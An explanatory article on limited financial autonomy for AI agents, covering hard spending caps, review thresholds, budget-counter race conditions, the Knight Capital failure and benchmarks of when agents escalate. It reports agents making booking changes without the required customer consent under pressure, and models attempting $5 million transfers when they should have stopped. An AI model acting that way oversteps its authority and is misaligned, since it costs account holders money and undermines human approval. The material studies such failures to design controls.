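# Graduated autonomy for AI agents that manage money: review thresholds, audit logs, collateral and insurance

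## How an AI agent can be given limited authority over money

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans actions and carries them out with software tools. An agent asked about flights can compare the fares, pick one and pay for it, whereas a chatbot replies with a list. By late 2026, some companies and consumers were letting agents pay vendors, book travel, trade and move funds, in some cases without a person confirming each payment.

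Under graduated autonomy, an agent's freedom to act alone depends on the stakes of the decision and on the agent's record. The account holder (the person or firm that owns the money) lets the agent handle small and routine payments and sends larger or more unusual ones to a reviewer. Software logs what happened and why. Contracts, pledged assets or insurance determine in advance who pays when the agent errs. Firms have long controlled staff spending in much the same way. It is uncertain whether the arrangement prevents ruinous losses, only reduces small ones, or only shifts losses to someone else.

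### How an agent reaches money

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in "agentic commerce", defines an autonomous financial agent by four properties. It holds money, or the means to pay, over time; plans and executes transactions independently; needs no human approval for each one; and deals with outside systems such as payment networks, exchanges and other agents. The definition excludes trading programs that follow fixed rules, chatbots that give financial advice but cannot act on it, and tools that wait for a person to confirm every trade. This is slightly too narrow for graduated autonomy, under which the same agent needs approval for some payments but not others. Under a wider definition that fits better, an agent manages money if it can start a payment or a trade, whether or not a person must then confirm it.

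How much harm an agent can do depends largely on how it gets access to the money. The least risky option is a virtual card, a card number with no physical card, which the issuer can create for one purpose, cap and cancel. An agent can use a bank account by sending instructions through a programming interface that the bank or a financial-technology company provides for software, or by logging in with the customer's username and password, which gives it every power the customer has. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), an article for the news site Axios, that major American banks have detected agents inside customer accounts, generally using the customer's own login. A brokerage account lets the agent place orders for shares and other assets, so it can lose money even when a trade goes as intended. If the broker also lends, the loss can exceed what the account held.

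An agent can also be given access to a digital wallet, the best-known kind of which holds cryptocurrency. The agent either controls the wallet's private key, the secret number that authorises transfers, or has a delegated right to sign. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, connects a language model to a wallet in this way. Some newer protocols remove the checkout. Under x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase initiated, a web server responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. A completed transfer on a blockchain is normally final, whereas a cardholder can dispute a charge and sometimes get the money back. Mao and colleagues count irreversibility among the features of finance that general research on language-model security tends to neglect.

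### Four levels of autonomy

The same survey sorts agents by how much they may do before a person looks. Its scale has four levels:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses data and makes recommendations, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent proposes transactions and executes pre-approved types within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions.
- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions on its own within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically.
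- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation, and people set the goals and constraints but oversee no individual transaction.

Mao and colleagues concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, which they think bring risks that supervised settings do not have. The border between supervised and delegated is unclear, however, because it depends on the difference between "strict limits" and "policy constraints", and the definitions give no figures for either. One agent can also operate at several levels at once. For example, it may buy printer paper without being asked but only recommend a change of bank. The levels therefore describe kinds of decision better than they describe whole agents, and graduated autonomy means choosing a level for each kind.

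Chief financial officers already seem to separate advice from action in this way. *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reports a survey in which 52% of them said they would use autonomous AI to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

### What companies offered in late 2026

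By 5 November 2026, according to PYMNTS, the financial-technology companies issuing corporate cards to agents included Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate. These cards give agents different kinds of authority. Only a person can create a Mercury agent card, and that person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit on it, according to Mercury's help page *Agent cards*. In July, Corpay began letting approved agents create virtual cards themselves, within the payment controls the company already uses, as Bacudo reported in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments* (2026). Each Ramp card serves one agent and one transaction, and Ramp's *AI agent spending controls* states that the agent inherits the approval chain of the employee who issued the card. Ramp's cards do not work for subscriptions or other recurring bills, according to its developer documentation, *Agent cards*.

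The payments company Stripe currently lets businesses give agents more authority than consumers can. In Link, its consumer wallet, a person must approve every request before the agent receives a one-time card. Stripe plans to let people set limits and choose when the agent may go ahead without approval, according to *Giving agents the ability to pay*. Under Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, developers can tighten a card's controls when a task changes, loosen them when someone approves more budget, or remove them for "trusted agents".

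A spending cap doesn't restrict what an agent buys or from whom. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller, it stays within its spending limit but exceeds its authority.

Retailers disagree about whether to admit outside agents. On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which give each shopping agent its own profile in the customer's account. The customer either approves every purchase or lets the agent buy up to a limit, for which Walmart suggests $50, $100 or $200. The company did not state whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month, as Rijo noted in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026). A limit of $100 per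 order would not cap total spending unless the number of orders were also capped. Walmart planned to launch the profiles within a month of the announcement. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and in September it shut out Muse, which Meta had just released, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

Several American banks have sided with Amazon. Mills reported on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks had authorised, or were moving towards, read-only access, which is Level 0 on the survey's scale. Part of the difficulty is that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed what an agent is doing in the account. It is less clear how much has gone wrong. Bank executives told Axios they had grave concerns, while a Morgan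 Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

### The Acme example

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case that combines limits, review and records. It is a white paper from ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment verification, and the case illustrates a design but is not evidence of results. In it, a firm called Acme has a purchasing agent that may pay approved vendors of cloud services up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. The agent may not delegate this authority.

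When an established vendor sends a routine invoice for $3,800, the agent prepares the payment. Software outside the agent then checks the payment against the limits and the list of vendors, sets aside $3,800 of the month's allowance, and issues a credential that works only for this payment. No person has to approve it. If two payments of $4,000 are requested at the same time when only $5,000 of the allowance remains, one goes through and the other fails.

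The agent may draft a $50,000 payment to a new vendor but cannot send it. Jane, the finance director, must approve it, and because it exceeds $25,000, a second person must approve it too. Both approve exactly the same instruction, so their approvals become void if anyone later changes the destination account. The approvals cover only that payment, and the same $5,000 and $25,000 thresholds apply to the next invoice.

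The $5,000 figure is both a hard limit and a review threshold. A hard limit is a bound that software outside the agent enforces whatever the agent decides. A review threshold is the amount above which a payment waits for approval, and passing such a payment to Jane is an escalation. The two amounts can differ. For example, a firm could hold payments above $5,000 for a person's approval and refuse any payment above $50,000.

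Jane's own authority is limited in much the same way as the agent's. She can approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. Signing limits and two-person approval are ordinary practice in human firms; 57% of the finance chiefs in a survey that PYMNTS reported in November 2026 require two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* points out that an employee can explain an odd charge or ask for an exception, while an agent's card is simply declined. An employee may also notice a problem that no rule mentions, and Blackburn and colleagues argue that handing payments to agents removes that person. Requiring two people to approve large payments restores only some of this protection because, as the white paper concedes, a fraudster can deceive a properly authorised approver about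 an invoice, and people who satisfy every formal rule can collude.

### Tracing a decision, answering for it, paying for it

Calls for agents to be "accountable" conflate three demands. Suppose an approved vendor bills Acme $4,900 for a service it never delivered, and the agent pays. Acme may want to trace the decision by finding out which agent paid, under whose permission and on what evidence. It may also want a particular person to answer for the decision by explaining it and putting things right. That person is presumably Jane, since the record shows that she delegated the authority. And Acme will certainly want the vendor, the agent's provider, an insurer or anyone else who owes the $4,900 to repay it, since Acme otherwise bears the loss.

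A firm can have any of these without the others. It may keep a perfect log but have no means of refunding a loss, or have insurance that covers a loss no one ever explains. The ChainIT design keeps detailed records and gives Acme a person to question, but it provides no money to cover losses. The deploying firm is responsible for its own policy rules, subject to the law and its contracts. Walmart's profiles also mainly help with tracing. They keep an agent's purchases separate from the customer's own, which would be mixed together if the agent signed in with the customer's password. Rijo begins his article by asking who answers when the agent buys the wrong thing.

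### Frequent losses and catastrophic ones

A catastrophic loss is one large enough to ruin the account holder or to exceed what the responsible parties can pay. It has no fixed dollar threshold, because losing the Acme agent's whole monthly allowance of $25,000 would do little harm to a large company but could close a small one. The second condition can be met when many account holders lose money at once. If a single fault emptied the monthly allowance at 10,000 firms like Acme, each might survive, but a provider or insurer that had promised to reimburse them all would owe $250 million.

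The frequency of losses and their size need to be considered separately. A firm that loses $200 one hundred times a year and a firm with a 1% chance each year of losing $2 million both lose an average of $20,000 a year. The first firm can treat its losses as a routine business expense. The second may go decades without a loss, but if it has reserves of $500,000, a single $2 million loss would bankrupt it.

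Data on everyday errors are therefore weak evidence about the risk of ruin. In Ramp's own data on 50,000 businesses, reported by PYMNTS, companies that used agents to manage expenses saw spending events outside company policy fall by 62% over two years. Ramp sells the product. Its figure also counts events regardless of their size, so one bad payment big enough to close a firm would barely change it.

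Acme's limits instead cap how much the agent can lose, without improving its choices. Acting alone, it can lose at most $25,000 in a month, or $300,000 in a year if nobody notices. For payments above the agent's limit, Acme relies on Jane and her second approver, who can send up to $100,000 at a time if a false vendor convinces them both.

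## Hard limits on what an agent can spend

A limit on each payment and a limit on the month's total together cap what Acme's agent can lose by acting alone at $25,000 a month. Either limit would protect Acme much less by itself. The cap holds only if the software outside the agent counts correctly and every payment passes through it, and either condition can fail.

### Six kinds of limit

A hard limit can restrict the size of each payment, the running total, the pace of payments, the recipients or the money available. If the agent trades, a limit can also restrict its position, meaning the amount of an asset it holds or, if it has sold borrowed assets, the amount it owes.

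| Kind of limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The size of any one payment | The number of payments |
| Cumulative | The total over a day, a month or the life of a card | How many periods pass before someone notices a problem |
| Rate | The number of payments in a period | Their size |
| Approved payees | Who can receive money | How much they receive, and for what |
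| Funded balance | Everything paid from one account until someone refills it | Debts that the agent runs up elsewhere |
| Trading position | The amount held or owed | How far the price moves |

Card issuers and banks already offer most of these limits. Under Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a business can cap each payment, cap the total over a period, and restrict a card to certain countries or categories of merchant, such as airlines. Restricting a card to named merchants is still in private preview. Unless a firm checks merchants' names itself, "approved payees" may only mean approved categories of merchant, so an agent limited to hotels can pay any hotel. A cap of $40 a week on fast food doesn't limit spending in other categories, which the business must block with a separate setting.

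A rate limit can be a maximum number of card transactions per day, as in *Card spending controls*, the documentation of the German bank Solaris. A funded balance is simpler because nobody has to define a period. Stripe checks that the account behind a card holds enough money before approving a purchase, according to its *Issuing authorizations*. If Acme keeps $10,000 in that account, Stripe will not approve more than $10,000 in total on the cards of Acme's agent until someone adds money, but an automatic top-up would remove this protection.

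### Acme's worst case

Suppose a fault or a fraudster makes Acme's agent pay out as much as it can. If the $5,000 cap on each payment were the only limit, the agent could lose $490,000 in 100 payments of $4,900 without triggering a review, and it could keep paying until Acme ran out of money. Small payments may also get less scrutiny of other kinds. PYMNTS cites a study in which 61% of firms reserved real-time identity signals for high-value or high-risk payments.

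The monthly cap stops this after five payments, which total $24,500, because a sixth payment of $4,900 would exceed the $25,000 limit. A thief who chose the amounts well could get the full $25,000 but no more.

That result depends on what "monthly" means. If the allowance resets on the first of each calendar month, the agent can pay out $25,000 just before midnight on 31 January and another $25,000 just after, so Acme loses $50,000 within minutes. A rolling cap, which counts spending over the previous 30 days, would limit the same burst to $25,000. Cross River, an American bank that issues cards, offers rolling windows for daily and weekly limits, and either a calendar month or a rolling 30 days for monthly ones, according to its *Velocity controls* documentation. Stripe describes the limits on agents' cards as applying over "a rolling period", but its general page on spending controls has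 all date-based intervals starting at midnight UTC. A cautious firm would plan for a reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter, when the finance staff may have gone home.

Under either definition, the loss grows if discovery is slow. If nobody notices for 45 days, Acme can lose two full allowances, or $50,000, under a rolling 30-day cap. With a calendar cap it can lose three, or $75,000, because 45 days starting on 31 January include parts of three months.

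A rate limit gives people more time to notice a problem. If Acme also allowed only two payments a day, the agent would need three days to spend $25,000, and someone might read a bank statement in that time. The burst around midnight would also shrink, from ten payments totaling $50,000 to four totaling $20,000. The drawback is that an agent with three legitimate invoices to pay on one day must leave one of them until the next.

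### A limit in the prompt

A spending limit written in the prompt, the developer's instructions to the language model, is not a hard limit, although it is the easiest kind to set. If the model disregards "Never pay more than $5,000," nothing stops the payment.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, measured how well a similar rule holds under pressure. In the benchmark, an agent served simulated airline customers, and the airline's policy required it to describe any booking change and get an explicit "yes" first. Sikaroudi told the simulated customers to push back the first time the agent asked, with words such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again. With the rule in the prompt, an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 made a change without a yes in 29 of 128 runs, and one running on the older gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50 tasks. In a second version, software withheld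 the booking-change tools until the customer's message contained a yes. The agent in this version made no unconfirmed changes, and the difference in tasks completed was not statistically significant.

The zero follows from the design, since the software and the scoring used the same test for a yes. The more informative result is that the prompted agent broke the rule under pressure but never did so when the Haiku customers were cooperative. A firm that tested a prompted limit only on ordinary requests would probably conclude that it worked. Checking outcomes would not reveal the problem either. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, and the benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the booking ended up as expected. A spending limit might hold better, since a dollar amount is less open to interpretation than consent, but Sikaroudi did not test one.

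### A counter in the agent's program

A developer can write a few lines of code that add up what the agent has spent and refuse any payment that would push the total over budget. This limit holds whatever the model outputs, as long as every payment goes through that code. If the agent also has a card number it can type into a website, the code will not count or block those payments.

Counters can also have bugs. Sikaroudi's software includes a counter that splits an agent's budget when the agent hands work to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so the first agent could increase its own allowance by handing over a negative sum.

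The best record of such failures concerns computing bills, the fees that model providers charge for each call to a language model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to April 2026 across 21 frameworks for building agents, each based on a public report by a user or developer. In the wider collection of 110 entries, which adds feature requests and known gaps, the most common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. One user of Anthropic's coding tool spent $235 in four days, and the largest confirmed overrun was about $2,150. A second reader, who had not seen the original labels, agreed with 89% of Khan's classifications.

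Khan chose the projects and search terms because they pointed to failures, so the catalogue can't show how often agents overspend. The sums are also far too small to be catastrophic, and the agents were using computing power, not paying suppliers. The catalogue is still useful for the causes it records, because the counting problem is the same whether a program adds up computing fees or invoices.

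One way an agent can overspend is by dividing a job among sub-agents that work at the same time and share a budget. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents and a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent and each call to the model cost 23. In the unguarded version, each sub-agent checked the budget before its call, but the program recorded the cost only afterwards. All three checked while the recorded total was still zero, and together they spent 69 units in all 30 runs. In the guarded version, only one sub-agent at a time could check the budget, and the program set aside an estimated 31 units before each call. The sub-agents stayed within the budget in all 30 runs.

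Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers, so the 30 runs amount to little more than one run repeated. They show how the fault works, but not how common it is. The unguarded version would have stayed within a budget of 69 units or more. But the fault can occur even when the model behaves correctly, and it applies directly to payments. If $5,000 of Acme's allowance remained and three sub-agents all checked it before any of them paid $4,000, Acme would spend $12,000. ChainIT's design avoids this by setting money aside before each payment. Reserving too much can block spending that the budget would have covered. Khan's guarded version let only one call through, although two would have fitted, because it reserved more than each call turned out to need.

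Khan tested two tools that compare spending with the budget only after each call returns, so one call can always go over. The excess is a fraction of a cent when the agent is buying computing power. But with such a tool, Acme's agent could spend $24,999, make one more payment of $5,000 and finish the month at $29,999. Other frameworks count steps instead of money, and in Khan's tests their worst overshoot was 1,395% of the cap.

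### A limit at the bank, card issuer or wallet

The bank or card issuer is best placed to enforce the outer limit, because it handles the payment however the agent made it. A fault in the agent's program does not change the issuer's running total of what the agent has spent. The agent must also be unable to change the limit. On Mercury's cards, an agent cannot raise its own limit, according to PYMNTS.

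The cryptocurrency equivalent is a wallet contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them only under set rules. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms. In one, the owner approves a maximum sum that the agent may transfer. In the other, the wallet runs checks before each payment, which can include limits on the rate of payments and on the running total. Completed transfers are normally final, so checking them beforehand matters more here than on a card.

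Even an issuer's limits are inexact. Stripe's running totals can lag behind spending by up to 30 seconds. With a 30-second lag, if Acme's agent made a $4,900 payment every two seconds, it could send 15 payments, worth $73,500, before the monthly total caught up. Only the funded balance or a guarded counter of Acme's own could stop those payments. Tips and fees that arrive later can also push spending past a limit. In Stripe's example, a merchant takes $92 for a purchase approved at $75, leaving the business to dispute the extra $17.

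Firms that want finer control can have Stripe send each purchase to their own server for approval. The server can check whether the merchant fits the agent's task, or look for an unusual burst of payments. If the server doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so a monthly cap kept only on the firm's server would not be enforced for that purchase.

A limit on each card does not cap an agent's total spending if the agent has several cards. Stripe gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day if the business sets none, so an agent with ten such cards could spend $5,000 a day. A limit on the cardholder covers all of that holder's cards, but if the business lets the agent create cardholders, the agent could multiply that limit too. The overall limit therefore has to apply to something the agent cannot create more of, such as the company's funded balance. Limits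 on separate payment methods also add up, so a card and a wallet each capped at $25,000 a month together allow $50,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of missing limits in automated finance predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

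Knight had installed new code on the router's servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight, which still held an abandoned program. That program had once stopped sending orders when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the check for completed orders in 2005 and never retested the program. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending new orders for each of them after the market had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

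The trades totalled some 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have stopped few of them. Knight needed a limit on the total. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to any software that could block orders, and it had no automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure. Some of its trading groups had position limits that did not count orders sent but not yet filled, the same omission that let Khan's three sub-agents overspend. Knight also had a price control, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 did.

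Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen instead. The screen showed positions but not the limits, sounded no alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. At that morning's average pace, Knight's unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. Staff saw the account filling up but could not tell why. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program on those servers too. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

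An automatic stop at $2 million would very probably have kept the loss to a small fraction of $460 million. American law already required something close to it. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. Under its text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls reasonably designed to:

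- reject orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds set in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, judged one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it had not considered that the router itself might malfunction. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, as the SEC announced in October 2013.

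SEC staff later explained the rule in terms that would also suit an agent's limits. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must use automated checks before a trade whenever any electronic system helps to execute it. The broker must also coordinate controls that run separately on different markets. It may choose its own dollar thresholds, but it should be ready to show why it chose them and how they limit its exposure. A warning does not limit exposure by itself if a trader can dismiss it, as one did at Citigroup in 2022.

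A spending limit can be set at the wrong level. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines American brokers, lists common failings, including unreasonable thresholds and reliance on vendors' controls that the broker does not understand. FINRA also expects brokers to make sure that temporary increases are reversed. An agent's budget could likewise stay too high if someone raised it for one large purchase and forgot to lower it.

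### Losses that no spending cap bounds

A spending cap limits the money that leaves an account, but an agent that trades can lose more than it pays out. Suppose Acme's agent deposits $25,000 with a broker, borrows another $75,000 and buys $100,000 of shares. If the shares fall by 40%, they are worth $60,000, and Acme still owes $75,000. Acme has lost its deposit and must pay another $15,000, even though the agent never exceeded its monthly allowance.

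Selling borrowed shares is riskier, because a price can rise without limit. If the agent borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at $25, it receives $25,000 but must later buy the shares back. At $100 each, they cost $100,000, a loss of $75,000. A position limit restricts how many shares the agent can borrow and sell, but the loss still depends on the price. Brokers usually close such positions before the customer's deposit runs out, but a price can jump overnight before they can act. Acme also cannot rely on the broker's own thresholds, because Rule 15c3-5 exists to limit the broker's exposure, and a threshold that protects the broker may be far above what Acme can afford to lose. Acme would do better to deny the agent any power to borrow or to sell borrowed shares.

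Contracts create a similar gap. If the agent signs up for a service at $4,900 a month for three years, the first payment passes both of Acme's limits, yet Acme may have taken on a debt of $176,400. Blocking the later payments would breach the contract without cancelling what Acme owes. A limit would have to apply to the total commitment at signing to bound this loss, but a card issuer generally sees only the individual charges.

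An agent can give rise to legal claims without making a payment. If it emails customers' bank details to the wrong supplier, it spends nothing, but the customers may sue Acme for more than the agent's monthly cap. Knight's $12 million settlement likewise came on top of its market losses. A cap on one agent also does not limit the combined loss when a shared fault affects thousands of them.

### Bad purchases within the budget

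A well-placed cap does reduce the risk of ruin through the channel it covers, because it holds even when the agent is wrong about everything. The remaining losses include what Zhang and colleagues call "misuse under valid authorization", in which a payment satisfies every rule but is not one the account holder would have wanted. Acme's agent might renew software that no one uses, pay an approved vendor twice for the same work, or accept an inflated price. Five such purchases of $4,900 every month would all satisfy the rules and waste $294,000 in a year.

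Lowering the caps would reduce Acme's waste proportionally, but it would also make the agent less useful, since a $5,000 cap already blocks a genuine cloud bill of $5,200. Telling a needed purchase from a useless one requires information beyond the amount, date and payee's name, such as whether the work was done and whether anyone asked for it.

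## Setting the threshold for human review, and raising it

A reviewer can find out whether a supplier did the work and whether anyone asked for it, but this takes time and delays the supplier's payment. Acme therefore has to decide which payments are worth checking.

### When a review pays for itself

Let x be the amount of a payment, p the chance that the payment is wrong, d the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong payment, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, Acme loses p × x on average. A review prevents a fraction d of that loss, so it is worth its cost if

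p × d × x > c, or equivalently x > c ÷ (p × d).

Suppose 1% of payments are wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $15. A review then saves an average of half a cent per dollar paid, so the threshold is $15 ÷ 0.005 = $3,000. If the reviewer catches only 15% of wrong payments, the threshold rises to $10,000. A worse reviewer should see fewer payments because each review saves less per dollar, so only larger payments justify the $15 cost. Acme's actual threshold of $5,000 would be right if, for example, 0.6% of payments were wrong and reviewers caught half of those.

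Delay can make review a net loss for invoices of any size. If waiting for Jane's approval means that Acme loses a 1% discount for early payment, the review costs at least 1% of the invoice and saves 0.5% on average.

### Why average cost is the wrong guide to ruin

The formula compares averages, but a bankrupt firm has no later payments to balance its loss.

Suppose Acme has reserves of $500,000 and must pay $600,000 to a long-standing landlord, with a 0.004% chance that the payment goes astray. Reviewing it saves $12 on average and costs $15, so under the formula Acme would skip the review. Almost any owner would spend the $15, because x understates the harm. If the loss would destroy a business worth $3 million, the formula should use $3 million instead, which makes the review worth $60.

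Even with this correction, review alone doesn't adequately protect a firm from ruin. Suppose a firm makes 20 payments a year that are each large enough to bankrupt it, and it reviews all of them. If 1% are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, each payment has a 0.5% chance of ruining the firm, and the chance of ruin over the year is about 9.5%. Lowering the review threshold wouldn't help, since the firm already reviews all of these payments. To reduce the risk, it would have to pay in stages, find a better reviewer, or limit how much a single payment can put at risk.

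### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

The formula has a long history in machine learning. In 1970, C. K. Chow calculated how many errors a recognition system avoids for each difficult case it declines to classify. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a modern version for language-model agents. If the agent's confidence is accurate, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error). If a review costs $15, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 99.5% sure with $3,000 at stake, or at least 90% sure with $150 at stake.

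This is the payment formula with d set at 100%. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that Chow's rule is the special case in which the second decision-maker is always right. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the agent with $3,000 at stake should escalate when its confidence is below 99%, rather than below 99.5%.

Research on "learning to defer" drops the assumption that the reviewer is perfect. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a model to decide when to hand over a case, adapting to the particular expert. For example, Jane may be good at noticing a changed bank account but poor at judging whether a cloud-computing bill is inflated. A learned rule would send her the account changes and send the bills to someone who knows the prices. More recent work covers how to divide cases among several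 experts, according to the review of the field in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026).

Acme would struggle to train such a rule on its own data. At the rates above, 1,000 reviews would yield about five caught errors, far too few to learn what Jane is good at. A card issuer or software provider that serves thousands of firms could collect enough.

### When a simple cap is the best form of delegation

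Bengt Holmström studied a related problem with human subordinates, in which a boss knows less than a subordinate about the right decision and cannot use pay to correct the subordinate's bias. The boss can only choose which decisions to allow. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek showed that the best choice is to allow everything within a single range when the two parties' preferences are close enough. If the subordinate always wants to spend more than the boss would, only the top of the range matters, and it acts as a spending cap.

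Suppose the right amount for a purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000, the agent always wants to spend $2,000 too much, and the harm grows with the square of the error. The best spending cap is then $8,000. It affects the agent's choice only when the right amount is above $6,000, and in those cases the right amount averages $8,000. If the agent wanted to spend $3,000 too much, the best cap would be $7,000.

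The result assumes that the agent knows the right amount and consistently tends to spend more than that. This may describe an agent whose training rewarded it for completing purchases. It poorly describes an agent that usually pays correctly but sometimes accepts a false invoice, because a false invoice can be for any amount. The theory therefore supports a cap against overspending, but it gives little reason to use the amount as the only trigger for review.

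### Triggers other than the amount

The threshold should change whenever the chance of an error or the share of the money that Acme could recover changes. The table uses invented error rates and a $15 review that catches half of wrong payments.

| Payment | Chance of error | Share lost if wrong | Review above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any payment, nothing else known | 1% | All | $3,000 |
| Established vendor, usual bank account | 0.2% | All | $15,000 |
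| New payee | 5% | All | $600 |
| Card charge that is often refundable | 1% | 20% | $15,000 |
| Payment at an unusual time | 9% | All | About $330 |

On these figures, a single threshold of $3,000 would waste reviews on established vendors and miss most of the new payees worth checking. Software can also easily test whether a payee is new. The test has to cover changes of bank account as well as new names, because a fraudster can pose as an existing vendor and ask for payment to a different account.

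Reversibility reduces the money lost to each error, though it doesn't affect how often the agent is wrong. If Acme can usually recover 80% of a disputed card charge, reviewing that charge saves only a fifth as much as reviewing an irreversible cryptocurrency transfer of the same size.

The last row depends on how much more often wrong payments arrive at odd times than sound ones do. Suppose 20% of wrong payments do, but only 2% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 payments, 10 are wrong, and the trigger flags 2 of those along with about 20 sound payments. About 9% of the flagged payments are then wrong, but the trigger misses 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The hour is a weaker sign of error with an agent than with an employee, since an agent may pay ordinary bills at 3 a.m. A second invoice from a vendor that usually sends one a month would probably be more informative.

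Some designs already combine these conditions. Blackburn and colleagues assign each payment to one of three risk tiers based on the payee's history, the payment's value and reversibility, and any anomalies in behaviour or device. The tier sets how rigorous the checks must be. Separate rules determine whether the payment goes through, so software can allow a high-risk payment and refuse a low-risk one.

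*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, runs eight checks in a fixed order, including the amount, a list of approved addresses, a review of first payments and a minimum balance. A payment goes through if it passes all eight under any one of the agent's policies; otherwise it goes to review. The most permissive policy therefore determines whether a payment needs review. If Acme added a $600 limit for new vendors but forgot an older policy that allowed $5,000 to anyone, the new limit would have no effect. The protocol requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, but that wouldn't catch an existing policy that is too broad.

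### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent may also notice problems that no fixed rule covers, such as an invoice that doesn't match the order. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent continually estimate its chance of success and hand the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit justifies it. The method worked in simulations but failed when the agent's estimates were inaccurate.

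DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' estimates of their own accuracy are often inaccurate. They tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including 20,000 loan applications. Each model predicted the human's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The models were right 75% to 80% of the time on average, but their implied estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%. They also differed greatly in how readily they escalated. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%.

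When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, and let it reason for longer, the share of cost-minimising choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model that they trained to write out the cost calculation got almost every case right, but they had told it how accurate predictions were for each kind of case. Without that figure, it made up its own and got about 84% right. The models can learn the arithmetic fairly easily, but an agent in use must also estimate p itself, because nobody can tell it the value.

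Agents that can act do no better. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or query the other, for example because two instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were not noticeably more careful when a task would change something, such as by sending money. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those cases, against 61.8% when the task was only to report or check something. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have stopped, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better. Among those tested, newer versions of Claude and Gemini stopped more reliably than older ones, but newer GPT-5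 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at stopping.

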